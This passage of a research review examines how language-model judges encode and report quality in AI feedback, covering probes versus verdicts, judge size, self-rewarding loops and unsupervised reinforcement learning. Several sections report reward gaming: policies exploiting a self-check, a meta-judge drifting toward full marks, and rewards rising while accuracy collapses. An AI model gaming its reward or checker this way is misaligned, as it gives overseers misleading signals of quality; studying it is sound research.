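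LLMBar provides better evidence for a real gap. The probe still reached 68.6% there without surface features, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.55. On a subset that Mukherjee and Sitaram balanced for length, the probe scored 68.4% and the verdicts scored 48.2%. The judges' median accuracy on the easy part of the same benchmark was 89%, so the gap isn't simply due to incompetent judges.

The gap is absent on JudgeBench and hh-rlhf, where length is no help. It is also absent on two benchmarks in Indian languages, where the judge scores one answer at a time against a rubric, so the order and relative length of two answers cannot affect the score. Mukherjee and Sitaram take this as confirmation that probes help when surface features mislead the verdict. But on both Indian-language benchmarks, the judges' scores and the probes' readings were almost uncorrelated with the human scores. The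 models may encode little about quality in these settings, as Young would expect where pretraining text is scarce, or the test, with only 80 human scores per benchmark, may have been too small to detect what they encode.

### Recovering what the verdict leaves out

Such a gap would matter less if a better prompt could close it. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested several remedies on six judges and four benchmarks, using 256 human labels for the probe.

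| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Verdict on one order | 56.8% |
| Majority vote over five sampled verdicts | 58.1% |
| Verdict averaged over both orders | 60.0% |
| Prompt telling the judge to ignore length and position | 61.7% |
| Probe | 68.2% |

The improved prompt recovered some of the missing accuracy. It still trailed the probe by 17 points on LLMBar and RewardBench 2, but the probe had no advantage on the two benchmarks with weaker surface cues. The elicitation limit depends on the best possible prompt, so one prompt's failure to match the probe cannot establish it, though these results do show that an obvious correction is not enough to close the gap.

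Mukherjee and Sitaram found a direction in the judges' activations that carries length and erased it. This removed the judges' preference for longer answers but did not change their agreement with human labels. Evidently, the length bias had not been overriding a correct verdict that the judges already had.

Fine-tuning a small set of extra weights in each judge on the same 256 labels raised average accuracy across four judges and three benchmarks from 55.0% to 72.4%, compared with 63.4% for the probe. On LLMBar, accuracy rose from 43.7% to 88.1%, although the training may again have taught the judges to prefer short answers. The accuracy of a linear probe on the original activations is therefore not the limit for a judge that can be trained on human labels.

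In the experiment most relevant to AI feedback, Mukherjee and Sitaram labelled the same answer pairs with the judge's verdicts, the probe's predictions and human judgments. They trained a separate policy on each set of labels with DPO, then measured how often each policy agreed with human labels on held-out pairs.

| Benchmark and policy size | Verdict labels | Probe labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
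| LLMBar, 1.5 billion | 46.3% | 78.7% | 82.5% |
| LLMBar, 3 billion | 62.5% | 77.5% | 86.3% |
| RewardBench 2, 1.5 billion | 90.6% | 93.1% | 96.0% |
| RewardBench 2, 1.5 billion (another judge) | 94.0% | 95.1% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench 2, 3 billion | 92.3% | 93.4% | 96.3% |

On LLMBar, the verdict labels were right only 53% of the time, and the policies unsurprisingly learned little from them. The probe labels came from the same judge's activations and produced much better policies, so poor encoding cannot explain why training on the verdicts failed. It is less clear whether the policies trained on probe labels learned about quality, because always choosing the shorter answer scores about as well on this benchmark, and the recipe for this probe does not remove surface features. On RewardBench 2 the differences are small, and Mukherjee and Sitaram count the last one as a tie because it disappeared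 when they repeated the run.

Because the probe learned from human labels, the experiment also falls outside self-generated preference training.

### Probes that need no labels

Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, avoided most of that human help. They gave the judge two answers followed by a completed verdict, such as "the more coherent summary is Choice 1", recorded the activation at the final token, and then did the same with "Choice 2". Subtracting one vector from the other cancels what the two texts share, and subtracting each verdict's average over the dataset removes the effect of the words "1" and "2". The remaining differences should mainly reflect whether the stated verdict fits the judge's own assessment.

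If a model internally represents which verdict is correct, the differences between its activations for opposing verdicts should vary most along a direction that separates correct verdicts from incorrect ones. This direction is the differences' first principal component, and a probe can find it without labels. Maiya and colleagues tested this on four model families and six datasets of text quality and common-sense reasoning. The unlabelled probe beat prompted verdicts, averaged over both orders, in every case except one very small model. Probes trained on labels did even better, especially on subjective qualities such as coherence. In Llama 3.1 70B, both kinds of probe also held up better than prompting on adversarial LLMBar, though all three methods lost accuracy there.

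This is better evidence for Young's explanation than a probe trained on labels, because people supplied the question and the answers to compare, but not the judgments. In principle, developers could use such a probe as the judge in AI feedback and bypass some of the elicitation limit. They would still need one bit of outside information to determine which end of the direction means "better", because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. The probe also finds whichever feature varies most, and if that isn't the judge's assessment, nobody will notice without labels. None of the six datasets tests harmfulness, so it remains open whether the method works for the values that constitutions usually address.

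### How probe results go wrong

*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) shows how easily errors in the procedure can inflate a probe's accuracy. The paper uses pairs of answers from hh-rlhf and Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a small model that runs its layers four times for each token. The first version reported that a small neural network reading the activations picked the preferred answer 95.2% of the time, and a linear probe 84.5%. The third version reports 64.7% and 61.5%.

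The two corrections have different causes. Kirin had tested the neural network with the preferred answer always in first place, and the network had learned to favour whatever came first. With the preferred answer in second place, its accuracy fell to 19.2%. The linear probe's error came from a leak between training and test data. Each pair had produced two rows, one the exact negative of the other, so a linear probe that had memorised one row would automatically get the other right. Some pairs had one row in the training set and the other in the test set.

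A third mistake lowered the accuracy of the linear probe in the second version. Kirin had shortened long conversations by cutting off the end, the only part where the two members of a pair differ. As a result, the model received two identical inputs in 615 of 8,000 test pairs, and Kirin's rule counted all of them as errors. Mukherjee and Sitaram's procedure guards against position bias and mirrored rows because it combines both orders into one set of features per pair.

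Kirin's corrected figures are useful because the model read each conversation without being asked to judge anything, so its vectors are closer to Young's $h$ than those of a judge with two answers in its prompt. The linear probe's accuracy of 61.5% corresponds to a correlation of 0.35. Noisy labels could make this estimate of $\rho$ much too low. If, for a hypothetical example, the human labels were right 75% of the time and their errors were unrelated to the probe's, the probe would be choosing the better answer in 73% of pairs, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.66.

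Kirin's probe, trained on 32,000 pairs, scored higher than both Mukherjee and Sitaram's probes, which averaged 55.5% on hh-rlhf, and their judges' verdicts, which averaged 58.2%. The comparison is loose because the models and test pairs were different, but it suggests that the gap between probes and verdicts on hh-rlhf may have vanished partly because their probes had too few labels to learn from.

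The paper also tests two of Young's simplifications. A small nonlinear network that scored each answer separately reached 64.9%, 2.3 points better than a linear probe on the same inputs, so the linear probe misses a modest part of the readable information. A network that read both answers together reached 65.6%. Its lead of 0.7 points (95% interval 0.0 to 1.4) was too small to settle whether comparing the answers adds anything. This result is compatible with Young's assumption that each answer has its own score.

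The probes also generalise poorly across benchmarks. Mukherjee and Sitaram used the same simple procedure to train a probe on seven benchmarks and test it on the eighth, holding out each benchmark in turn. The probe beat the judge's verdict on only one of the eight. A version designed to pool the datasets did transfer, but its average gain was 3 points. If every benchmark measured the same true quality along the same direction $v^*$, a probe should transfer much better. The benchmarks may measure different qualities, or the probes may have learned features that predict the labels in only one benchmark. Either way, a high score on one benchmark is weak evidence that a judge encodes human values in general.

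Finally, a probe can read information that the judge did not use. This does not affect Young's ceiling theorem, which concerns the best possible reading of the representation. But Young's explanation of why judging helps requires the verdict to draw on the encoded values, and Mukherjee and Sitaram do not establish whether it does. They could change verdicts by replacing activations, typically from a little over halfway through the network onwards. The depth at which this began to work for a judge was almost uncorrelated with how much its probe improved on its verdicts.

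## How judging and value encoding change with model size

Young cites Lee and colleagues' finding that larger judges agree more often with people as evidence that larger models encode values better. But a judge's verdicts can also improve without any change in how it encodes values.

### Three sizes of judge

Lee and colleagues had three versions of PaLM 2 compare summaries of Reddit posts. They used only pairs on which human annotators were highly confident in their preference, which left 3,000 to 4,000 examples. The third column of the table gives $r$, the correlation between a judge's scores and true quality, calculated from agreement. Ordinary pairs are harder to judge and would give lower values.

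| Version of PaLM 2 | Agreement with people | As $r$ | Pairs where the judge chose the same position in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 78.0% | 0.77 | 18% |
| Small | 73.8% | 0.68 | 21% |
| Extra-small | 62.7% | 0.39 | 56% |

If the whole rise in $r$ came from better encoding, the minimum regret in Young's theorem would fall by more than 60% between the smallest judge and the largest. However, Lee and colleagues compared judges of different sizes on summary quality, not on harmlessness.

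They suggest that some of the trend comes from the smaller judges' sensitivity to the order of the answers. This is hard to assess because they averaged the verdicts over both orders. If position adds a fixed bonus to one answer's score, averaging cancels its effect on which answer wins, and the extra-small judge's low agreement must have another cause. But the judges wrote out their reasoning first, which can make a verdict nearly certain in either order. If the two orders give opposite, nearly certain verdicts, their average depends on tiny differences and may be little better than chance. If we assume 50% agreement on all the pairs in the last column, agreement on the remaining pairs is 84% for the large judge, 80% for the small one and 79% for the extra-small one.

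This calculation makes the extra-small judge look better than it is, because the 44% of pairs on which it gave the same verdict in both orders were probably the easiest. Even so, order effects could account for much of the gap between the two smaller judges. They would then count as an elicitation failure, unless position decides the verdict only because the judge represents the two summaries almost identically. The direction of the order effects also changes with size. When the judges chose the same position in both orders, the large judge chose the first position 94% of the time, while the small and extra-small judges chose the second 91% and 99% of the time.

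### From better labels to better policies

A larger judge is useful in AI feedback only if it produces a better policy. Lee and colleagues trained an extra-small policy on summaries, once with labels from the large judge and once with labels from the extra-small judge. The effect of the judge's size shrank at every stage.

| Measurement | Large judge | Extra-small judge |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that agree with people | 78.0% | 62.7% |
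| Reward model's agreement with people | 74.2% | 66.4% |
| Evaluators preferring the policy to the baseline | 71% | 68% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 59% | 59% |

The three-point difference in the third row was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). For the last row, Lee and colleagues estimated how evaluators' preferences depended on the relative length of two summaries, then calculated what the preference would have been at equal length. Both policies wrote longer summaries than the baseline, and the extra length accounts for much of their apparent improvement.

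The linear model predicts a larger effect. If qualities are normally distributed, the gain from AI feedback is proportional to $r$ for a given KL divergence, so the large judge's labels should produce about twice the gain of the extra-small judge's. The reward models' accuracies imply a ratio of about 1.4 instead. If the summaries from both policies and the baseline vary equally in quality, win rates of 71% and 68% correspond to gains of 0.78 and 0.66 standard deviations, a ratio of 1.2. Adjusting for length reduces the ratio to 1. This is only a rough test, because the two policies may have moved different distances from the starting model, but it gives little reason to expect large benefits from a larger judge.

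How developers use a judge may matter more than its size. In another run, the extra-small judge scored each summary from 1 to 10 during training, with no reward model in between. Evaluators preferred the resulting policy to the baseline 74% of the time, or 65% after adjusting for length. Both figures are higher than those for the policy trained on the large judge's labels, although Lee and colleagues did not compare the two policies directly. The extra-small judge's pairwise labels evidently had not passed on all of its useful information to the policy. Scoring one summary at a time also removes the order effects found in this judge's pairwise labels.

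Larger models generally do better on alignment tests. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, an early study of scale (2021), found this even when the only intervention was a prompt. It also argued that models which have trouble recognising good outcomes will have trouble producing them, so the accuracy of a model that scores answers should indicate how well a policy trained on its scores will do. However, when Lee and colleagues labelled summaries with the large judge under two prompts and trained a reward model on each set of labels, the less accurate reward model produced the better policy. It agreed with people 74.2% of the time, against 77.9% for the other. A modest rise in accuracy with size therefore doesn't necessarily lead to a better policy.

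Lee and colleagues also trained a reward model on human labels and the large judge's labels together. Evaluators preferred the resulting policy to the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. Young predicts that the gains from human and AI feedback roughly add up, but in this experiment they did not. Lee and colleagues think other ways of combining the labels might work better.

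### Judges that are stronger than the teacher

In many published experiments, the judge is more capable than the teacher, meaning the model or person that wrote the example answers for the policy's first round of fine-tuning. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) tested whether this difference explains the gains from AI feedback. They took prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of requests to chatbots. They fine-tuned several open models on example answers to a tenth of the prompts, then used the rest for DPO on a judge's verdicts.

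When GPT-3.5 wrote the example answers for fine-tuning and GPT-4 was the judge, AI feedback could raise a model's win rate by more than ten percentage points. But fine-tuning alone did as well or better when GPT-4 wrote the example answers for all the prompts. When GPT-4 both wrote the answers and acted as the judge, AI feedback added little or nothing. The pattern was the same with Claude in place of GPT-4. The judge also scored the final models, which should have favoured AI feedback.

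This suggests another explanation for the same-size result on summaries. Lee and colleagues' baseline had learned from summaries written by Reddit users, and evaluators preferred summaries from the policy trained with the large judge to those human-written ones 79% of the time. The baseline had therefore learned from weak examples, which left plenty of room for improvement even with an extra-small judge. Their dialogue experiment is harder to explain this way, because the starting policy was an instruction-tuned model that served as its own judge. Sharma and colleagues limit their claim to following instructions and leave open whether AI feedback is more useful for safety.

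They illustrate one reason for the failure with a simulated choice among 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers typically rank around the 80th percentile in quality, and the policy's around the 40th. Imitating the teacher produces a better policy than AI feedback does, even though the simulated judge labels pairs by true quality. Coverage is again the problem, because the policy produces hardly any answers as good as the teacher's for the judge to compare.

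Another experiment suggests that the policy's own representation matters. Llama 7B gained little from AI feedback, so Sharma and colleagues suspected that its answers gave the judge too little basis for a preference. They tested this by training Llama 7B and Mistral 7B on each other's preference data, all labeled by GPT-4.

| Model in training | Win rate with Llama's answers | Win rate with Mistral's answers |
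|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Changing the model made a difference of 23.5 points, compared with 2.6 for changing the data. The two models have about the same number of parameters and the judge was the same, so neither size nor the judge's encoding of values can explain the larger difference. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the models' representations differ in how much they can improve through preference training, but did not measure them. Some of the difference may also have existed before AI feedback began.

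Young's theory covers a judge and a policy that share one representation. When the judge is a separate model, the same linear assumptions imply that the policy's representation also limits what feedback can achieve, because the policy can only favour answers based on features that its own vectors contain. A larger judge that encodes values almost perfectly could therefore do little to improve a policy that encodes them badly.

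### Coherent values and human values

Other research asks how models' values themselves change with size. *Utility Engineering* (2025) represents a model's preferences by utilities, numbers that are higher for outcomes the model favours. It tests whether the utility of a lottery $L$ equals the average utility of its possible outcomes $o_i$, weighted by their probabilities $p_i$:

$$U(L) = \sum_i p_i\,U(o_i)$$

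If a model assigns one outcome a utility of 0.8 and another 0.2, it should assign a coin toss between them a utility of 0.5. Larger models deviate less from this rule on average. This also holds for lotteries over future events, such as an election, where the model has to estimate the probabilities itself.

This increase in coherence makes it more plausible that a large judge ranks answers on a single scale, as Young assumes. Coherence does not measure how well that scale matches human values. Reversing the sign of every utility leaves the errors in the equation unchanged, so a model with the opposite preferences would be equally coherent.

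A model's values can be consistent and still differ from people's. In *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. They placed models and people in a space of ten basic values, including power, tradition and self-direction. Larger closed models clustered tightly at the edge of the human range, while smaller open models were more scattered. Most models were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other. About 92% of the squared distance came from differences in the average answer.

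Size may have little to do with the clustering. The comparison doesn't separate size from whether a model is open or closed, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the clustering to alignment training. Survey answers are also a poor guide to what a model encodes, because a model could represent how people in many countries would respond and still give the answer its developers trained it to give.

Size may make judging worse by increasing self-preference. The judges in Mukherjee and Sitaram's study favoured their own answers 55.3% of the time, and this bias grew with model size, with a rank correlation of 0.63. Some of the preference may be deserved, because larger models tend to write better answers. In self-generated preference training, both answers usually come from the model being trained, so a bias towards its own work need not favour either one. But if the judge responds to its own typical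 style, it will favour the more typical answer, and training will behave more like sharpening than like learning from a constitution.

### Separating encoding from other effects of size

A larger model may encode values better, follow the constitution more closely and write better answers, all at once. We can measure only the product $r = \rho\cos\theta$ from its verdicts. Lee and colleagues' results fit an encoding quality $\rho$ of 0.80 at every size, with $\cos\theta$ rising from 0.49 to 0.96. They fit equally well if $\cos\theta$ is always 0.96 and $\rho$ rises from 0.41 to 0.80. A better prompt could in principle make the extra-small judge as good as the large one in the first case, but not in the second.

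Comparing probes with verdicts across model sizes would help to decide between these cases. Mukherjee and Sitaram's 64 evaluators range from 0.36 to 405 billion parameters, but none of the paper's tables gives probe or verdict accuracy by size. The paper does compare judges by quality. In the weakest quarter, verdicts averaged 50% accuracy with the responses shown in a single order, while probes reached 65%. In the strongest quarter, verdicts were 17 points more accurate than in the weakest, but probes were only 8 points more accurate. Weak judges' activations therefore held more usable information than their verdicts reflected. If small judges resemble weak ones, comparing verdicts across sizes overstates how much encoding improves. However, probes can learn from surface features such as length.

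A cleaner experiment would use models of several sizes with the same architecture, the same pretraining text and no safety training. All of them would be given the same answer pairs, written by an outside model and balanced for length, so that differences in the models' own writing would not affect the results. People would label the pairs separately for obvious harms, subtle ethical questions and norms specific to one culture. With 5,000 pairs in each category, an accuracy near 70% would have a standard error of about 0.65 percentage points.

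For each model, researchers would train a probe on activations recorded while the model read each answer without a judging prompt. Larger models have longer activation vectors, which give a probe more ways to fit the labels by chance. They would therefore reduce all the vectors to the same length, use the same number of training labels for each model, and run controls with shuffled labels. They would also collect each model's verdicts under many wordings of the constitution, with the answers shown in both orders. They would choose the best wording on one set of answer pairs and test it on another.

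Finally, they would train policies of every size with judges of every size, stopping each run at the same KL divergence. Comparing the policies in one row of this grid would isolate the effect of the judge, and comparing those in one column would isolate the effect of the policy. People would also pick the best of 50 answers from each starting policy to measure its coverage. The results would point to different reasons for the improvement:

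| Result as models get larger | Likely reason for better AI feedback |
|---|---|
| Probes and verdicts improve together, with a constant ratio between their correlations | Better encoding |
| Probes stay the same and verdicts approach them | Better elicitation |
| Neither improves, but people find better answers among the policy's samples | Better coverage |

The most direct test of Young's account would compare judges with equally accurate verdicts but different probe accuracies. If training on their verdicts produced equally good policies, the extra encoded information would have made no difference, and it would matter only if someone found a way to make the verdicts reflect it.

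Measurements at enough sizes would also allow researchers to fit a scaling law for encoding quality, which neither Young, Lee and colleagues nor Mukherjee and Sitaram provide. One natural form, with $N$ for the number of parameters, is

$$1 - \rho^2 = a + bN^{-c}$$

The constant $a$ is the share of the variance in quality that remains unencoded however large the model becomes. If $a$ is zero, enough scale removes the encoding ceiling. For norms that the pretraining text hardly mentions, $a$ might be large, and bigger models would soon stop helping. Lee and colleagues' results cannot determine these constants, because the parameter counts are not reported and a curve with three free constants can fit their three points exactly.

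Noise in human labels would also bias the estimate of $a$. Lee and colleagues report that annotators agree with each other 73% to 77% of the time. If two annotators agree 75% of the time because each is independently right about 85% of the time, a perfect judge would agree with a single label only about 85% of the time. The conversion formula would turn this into a correlation of 0.89, and the fitted curve would level off there even if $\rho$ continued to rise towards 1. Researchers would need several independent labels for each pair to estimate the noise and correct for it, so that they don't mistake this plateau for a limit on encoding.

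## Experiments that train a model repeatedly on its own judgments

Most comparisons of different-sized judges cover a single round of training. If developers repeat the process with the trained model as the next judge, its judgments change along with its answers, and the feedback may get better or worse from round to round.

### Self-rewarding and meta-rewarding models

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 70B repeatedly on its own judgments. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 answers written by people and 1,630 examples of judging. To make the judging examples, they had a version of the model score answers that people had already ranked, and kept the scores that matched the human ranking. In each round of self-training, the model wrote four answers to every new request and gave each answer three scores out of five under a fixed rubric. The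 answers with the highest and lowest average scores formed a preference pair for DPO. They count the initial fine-tuning on human data as the first of three iterations, so only two rounds used the model's own judgments.

| Measurement | After fine-tuning on human data | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average answer length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
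| Judge's agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |

GPT-4 judged the comparisons in the first row. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from a preference for long answers, since the answers more than doubled in length. Members of the team also compared answers to 50 requests without knowing which model wrote each answer, and the later models again did better.

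Training on judging examples from human data raised the model's agreement with people from 65.1% to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-training then added only three points. Yuan and colleagues suspect that self-training improved the model's judging by making it better at following instructions in general. That would be an improvement in elicitation, which clearly mattered in this experiment: before the model had seen any judging examples, its agreement with people was 65.1% when it used the chosen rubric and 26.6% when it used a different five-point scale. The second figure is probably so far below half because tied scores counted as errors. The model's answers hardly improved in mathematics and logical reasoning, which the team took as a sign that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. We would expect the same from Young's account.

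Two rounds of training are too few to show where improvement stops. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reports four, starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct, and tests the idea that self-rewarding saturates because it never trains the model to judge. The model writes 11 judgments of each answer. For the answer whose scores vary most, it then acts as a "meta-judge" and compares the judgments with one another. The judgments it prefers become training data for judging. To keep answers from growing longer, the researchers choose the shortest of the near-best answers as the winner of each pair and the longest of the near-worst as the loser. They apply the same length control to ordinary self-rewarding for comparison.

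| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for length | Before self-training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | 25.5% | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Meta-rewarding | 25.5% | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |

Self-rewarding gained only 0.6 points in the last round, while meta-rewarding gained 4.0. Better judging probably does not explain the difference. When each final model picked the best and worst of seven answers, GPT-4 agreed with the self-rewarding model's choices 64.4% of the time and the meta-rewarding model's 64.5%. On 170 pairs that GPT-4 had labelled, the meta-rewarding model agreed with the labels more often (57.4% to 53.0%), but each figure has a standard error of almost 4 points. Agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the improvement did not last.

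The meta-judge also became strongly biased toward high scores. It preferred the judgment that gave the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. Training on these preferences raised the judge's average score for the same answers from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. A judge that gives nearly every answer full marks provides little guidance, however well its representations separate good answers from bad. In rounds three and four, the team trained only the model's answering, not its judging. The drifting judge that Li and colleagues describe became harsher rather than more generous.

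### The generation-verification gap

Win rates combine the value of a model's judgments with changes in length and format. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, isolated the judgments by measuring how much they would improve a model's answers before any training. Let $J(f)$ be the average quality of policy $f$'s answers, and let $f[w_g]$ be the same answers after reweighting by the scores of a verifier $g$. The generation-verification gap is

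$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J(f[w_g]) - J(f)$$

The simplest reweighting discards every answer that scores below a threshold. In self-improvement, $f$ and $g$ are the same model. The relative gap is the gain on each question divided by the largest gain possible on that question, averaged over questions.

For a question with a right answer, we can write the gap in terms of three numbers. Suppose the policy is right with probability $p$, and the verifier accepts a share $a$ of its right answers and a share $b$ of its wrong ones. The definition then gives

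$$\mathrm{gap} = \frac{p(1-p)(a-b)}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

Suppose 40% of the policy's answers are right ($p = 0.4$), and the verifier accepts 80% of the right answers ($a = 0.8$) and 40% of the wrong ones ($b = 0.4$). Then 57% of the accepted answers are right, which is a gap of 17 points. Dividing that gap by the 60% of answers that were wrong gives a relative gap of 29%. A gap requires a verifier that accepts right answers more often than wrong ones ($a > b$) and a policy that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

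Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question from pretrained models that had not been fine-tuned, drawn from several families, and had each model check its own answers. On two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH, they asked the model to reason about an answer and then score it from 1 to 10. With this method, the relative gap rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the computation used in pretraining. The absolute gap did not, presumably because stronger models make fewer errors that checking could remove. The weakest models, including Llama 2 7B, had gaps of zero or less with nearly every checking method, even though they answered some questions correctly.

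The team also varied the verifier and the policy separately, and found that larger verifiers produced a larger gap. The gap shrank as the policy grew, because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot. Larger judges are therefore more useful even when everything else stays the same. As with Lee and colleagues' results, this could reflect better encoding or better elicitation.

### Tasks on which models cannot help themselves

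Two other tasks gave very different results for the Qwen-2 models. The table shows accuracy, with the gap in points after it.

| Task | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 13.9%, gap 0.04 | 29.1%, gap 0.79 | 41.5%, gap 0.28 |
| Sudoku, 4 by 4 | 0.6%, gap 0.04 | 2.1%, gap −0.07 | 8.8%, gap 16.99 |

The factual questions came from Natural Questions, a set of trivia-like queries. Song and colleagues suggest that a model answers them correctly only if it learned the fact in training, and that checking the answer draws on the same knowledge. Only the largest models benefited on sudoku, which should be ideal for self-improvement because a filled grid is far easier to check than to find. For Qwen-2 72B, keeping only the grids it accepted would raise accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%. The team explains that checking a grid still takes some reasoning,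 and that models have probably read many checks of mathematical working but few of sudoku grids. Whether checking is easier than solving therefore depends on the model as well as the problem.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found a much larger gap on facts. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on paraphrases of them. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it, and the gap tended to close with more training. When the team then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while the ability to confirm them declined more slowly.

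Much larger models show a similar gap on real facts with patchy coverage. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 gave the correct score about 50% of the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When judging scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of incorrect ones.

Davidson and colleagues gave the models a candidate answer to check, often the right one, whereas in the self-improvement study the model has to produce the right answer before it can recognise it. Its own wrong answers are also likely to be the ones it finds most plausible. A model can therefore hold information about a fact that self-judging never uses, because the model never produces the correct answer. Davidson and colleagues did not test whether the gap they measured would help a model choose among its own answers.

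### How the gap closes

Song and colleagues then repeated the cycle of answering, checking and training on GSM8K, with Qwen-1.5 models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all four sizes. The similar rates are not evidence against Young's theory, which predicts that a model with better representations will reach a higher level but doesn't predict that it will take more rounds.

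In the first round, the 7B and 14B models improved by more than their gaps allowed. The team traced the excess to formatting, since the models had learned to put the final answer where the benchmark's scoring program looked for it. If the team had not measured the gap separately, the excess would have looked like better reasoning.

The models' answers also became less varied, as in Sun and colleagues' experiments. The 7B model became more likely to give at least one right answer when sampled a few times, but less likely to when sampled many times. Song and colleagues suggest that the model fails to recognise some rare correct answers, so training removes them and the model settles on a wrong answer.

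Suppose that training raises the policy's accuracy on a question from 40% to 98%, while the verifier from the earlier example stays exactly as good as before. By the formula, the gap on that question falls from 17 points to 1. If the policy instead settles on a wrong answer and is right only 2% of the time, the gap is about 2 points. Averaged over many questions of both kinds, the gap would be close to zero even though many answers were still wrong.

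The form of the verdict also affects how soon the gap disappears. When the 7B model labelled its answers "Correct" or "Incorrect" without reasoning first, the gap disappeared after one round. These quick verdicts immediately pushed its accuracy on each question towards 0% or 100%, whereas verdicts with reasoning changed it only slightly on most questions. Both runs began with the same model, so the quality of its initial representations cannot explain why the gap disappeared sooner in one of them.

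### Rise and collapse in unsupervised reinforcement learning

Related research rewards a model for confidence or consistency, without asking it for explicit verdicts. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) studied such rewards on mathematics problems whose correct answers they withheld from training. One of the rewards uses a majority vote. The model solves a problem several times, and every solution that reaches the most common answer earns the reward. The study excludes general self-rewarding of the kind Yuan's team introduced, so it bears on AI feedback only by analogy.

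The team trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 problems. At first, using majority voting as the reward worked at least as well as training on the correct answers. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The team tuned the settings of five such rewards, and nearly every combination eventually made the model worse. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 training steps.

The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole solution led to very short solutions, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty per token led to repetition, because a model assigns a very high probability to the next word when it is repeating itself. With majority voting, the decline was more gradual. All of these rewards, like the log-probability reward that Fu and colleagues analyse, make outputs that are already likely even more likely.

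To see this on single problems, He and colleagues trained the model on each of 25 problems separately, using a confidence reward. The model's most likely answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more certain of it.

Training could still help with other problems, even when the highest-reward solution to the training problem was usually wrong. The team trained the model on six such problems, one at a time, and its answers to two unseen problems went from wrong to right. However, these were the same two problems on which the model had improved when it trained on them directly, so the choice favoured a good result. The model did not collapse within 600 steps when it trained on 128 problems or fewer, but it did with 512 or more.

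He and colleagues propose using the timing of the collapse to predict which models will benefit from ordinary reinforcement learning with correct answers. Their "model collapse step" is the step at which the accuracy of the majority-vote reward drops below 1%. Across seven models, those that collapsed later gained more from ordinary training, and measuring the collapse step used 5.6 times fewer tokens than that training. In the quickest version of the test, one group of models collapsed at 14 to 22 steps and the other at 112 to 195, so the correlation may mostly reflect a difference between the groups. They also claim that the indicator needs no correct answers. The training doesn't use them, but calculating the reward's accuracy requires them.

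Whether a model improves before it collapses depends heavily on the starting model. In He and colleagues' experiments, the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B failed by step 40, while a fine-tuned version improved briefly before failing. *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (Zhang, Cheng and Chu, 2026) tested five rewards based on certainty and length. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct got worse from the start under all five. Two Qwen3 models improved under four of them, including a pure length penalty, which favours shorter solutions. The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

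| Model | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained with a length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 42.7% | 51.0% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 41.0% | 62.6% | 63.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 24.9% | 26.4% | Collapsed |

The length penalty ignores both whether a solution is right and how confident the model is. Yet training with it worked slightly better on average than training with correct answers for both Qwen3 models. Before training, the 8B model scored lower than the 1.7B model, which suggests that something other than mathematical ability was limiting its score, perhaps solutions too long to finish. Zhang and colleagues also stopped each run at its best validation accuracy, which can't be measured without correct answers. A large gain from an unsupervised reward is therefore weak evidence that the model can judge its own work.

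Llama gained only 1.5 points even when rewarded for correct answers, which fits the idea that models that collapse early gain little from ordinary reinforcement learning. Its collapse isn't evidence that it encodes values poorly, because none of the rewards were based on its judgments of quality.

In an experiment closer to AI feedback, He and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and prompted each model to check its own solutions. The accuracy of the verdicts dipped at around step 200 as the policy began to exploit the checker, then recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. The pretrained 1.7B model improved with only one of two checking prompts. A version trained to follow instructions improved with both, and its accuracy rose from above 60% to over 80%. The team classes this check with external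 rewards, which don't depend on the model's confidence. But the model still has to carry out the check, and the effect of the prompt suggests that whether it could do so depended on how it was asked.

### A test for the cause of saturation

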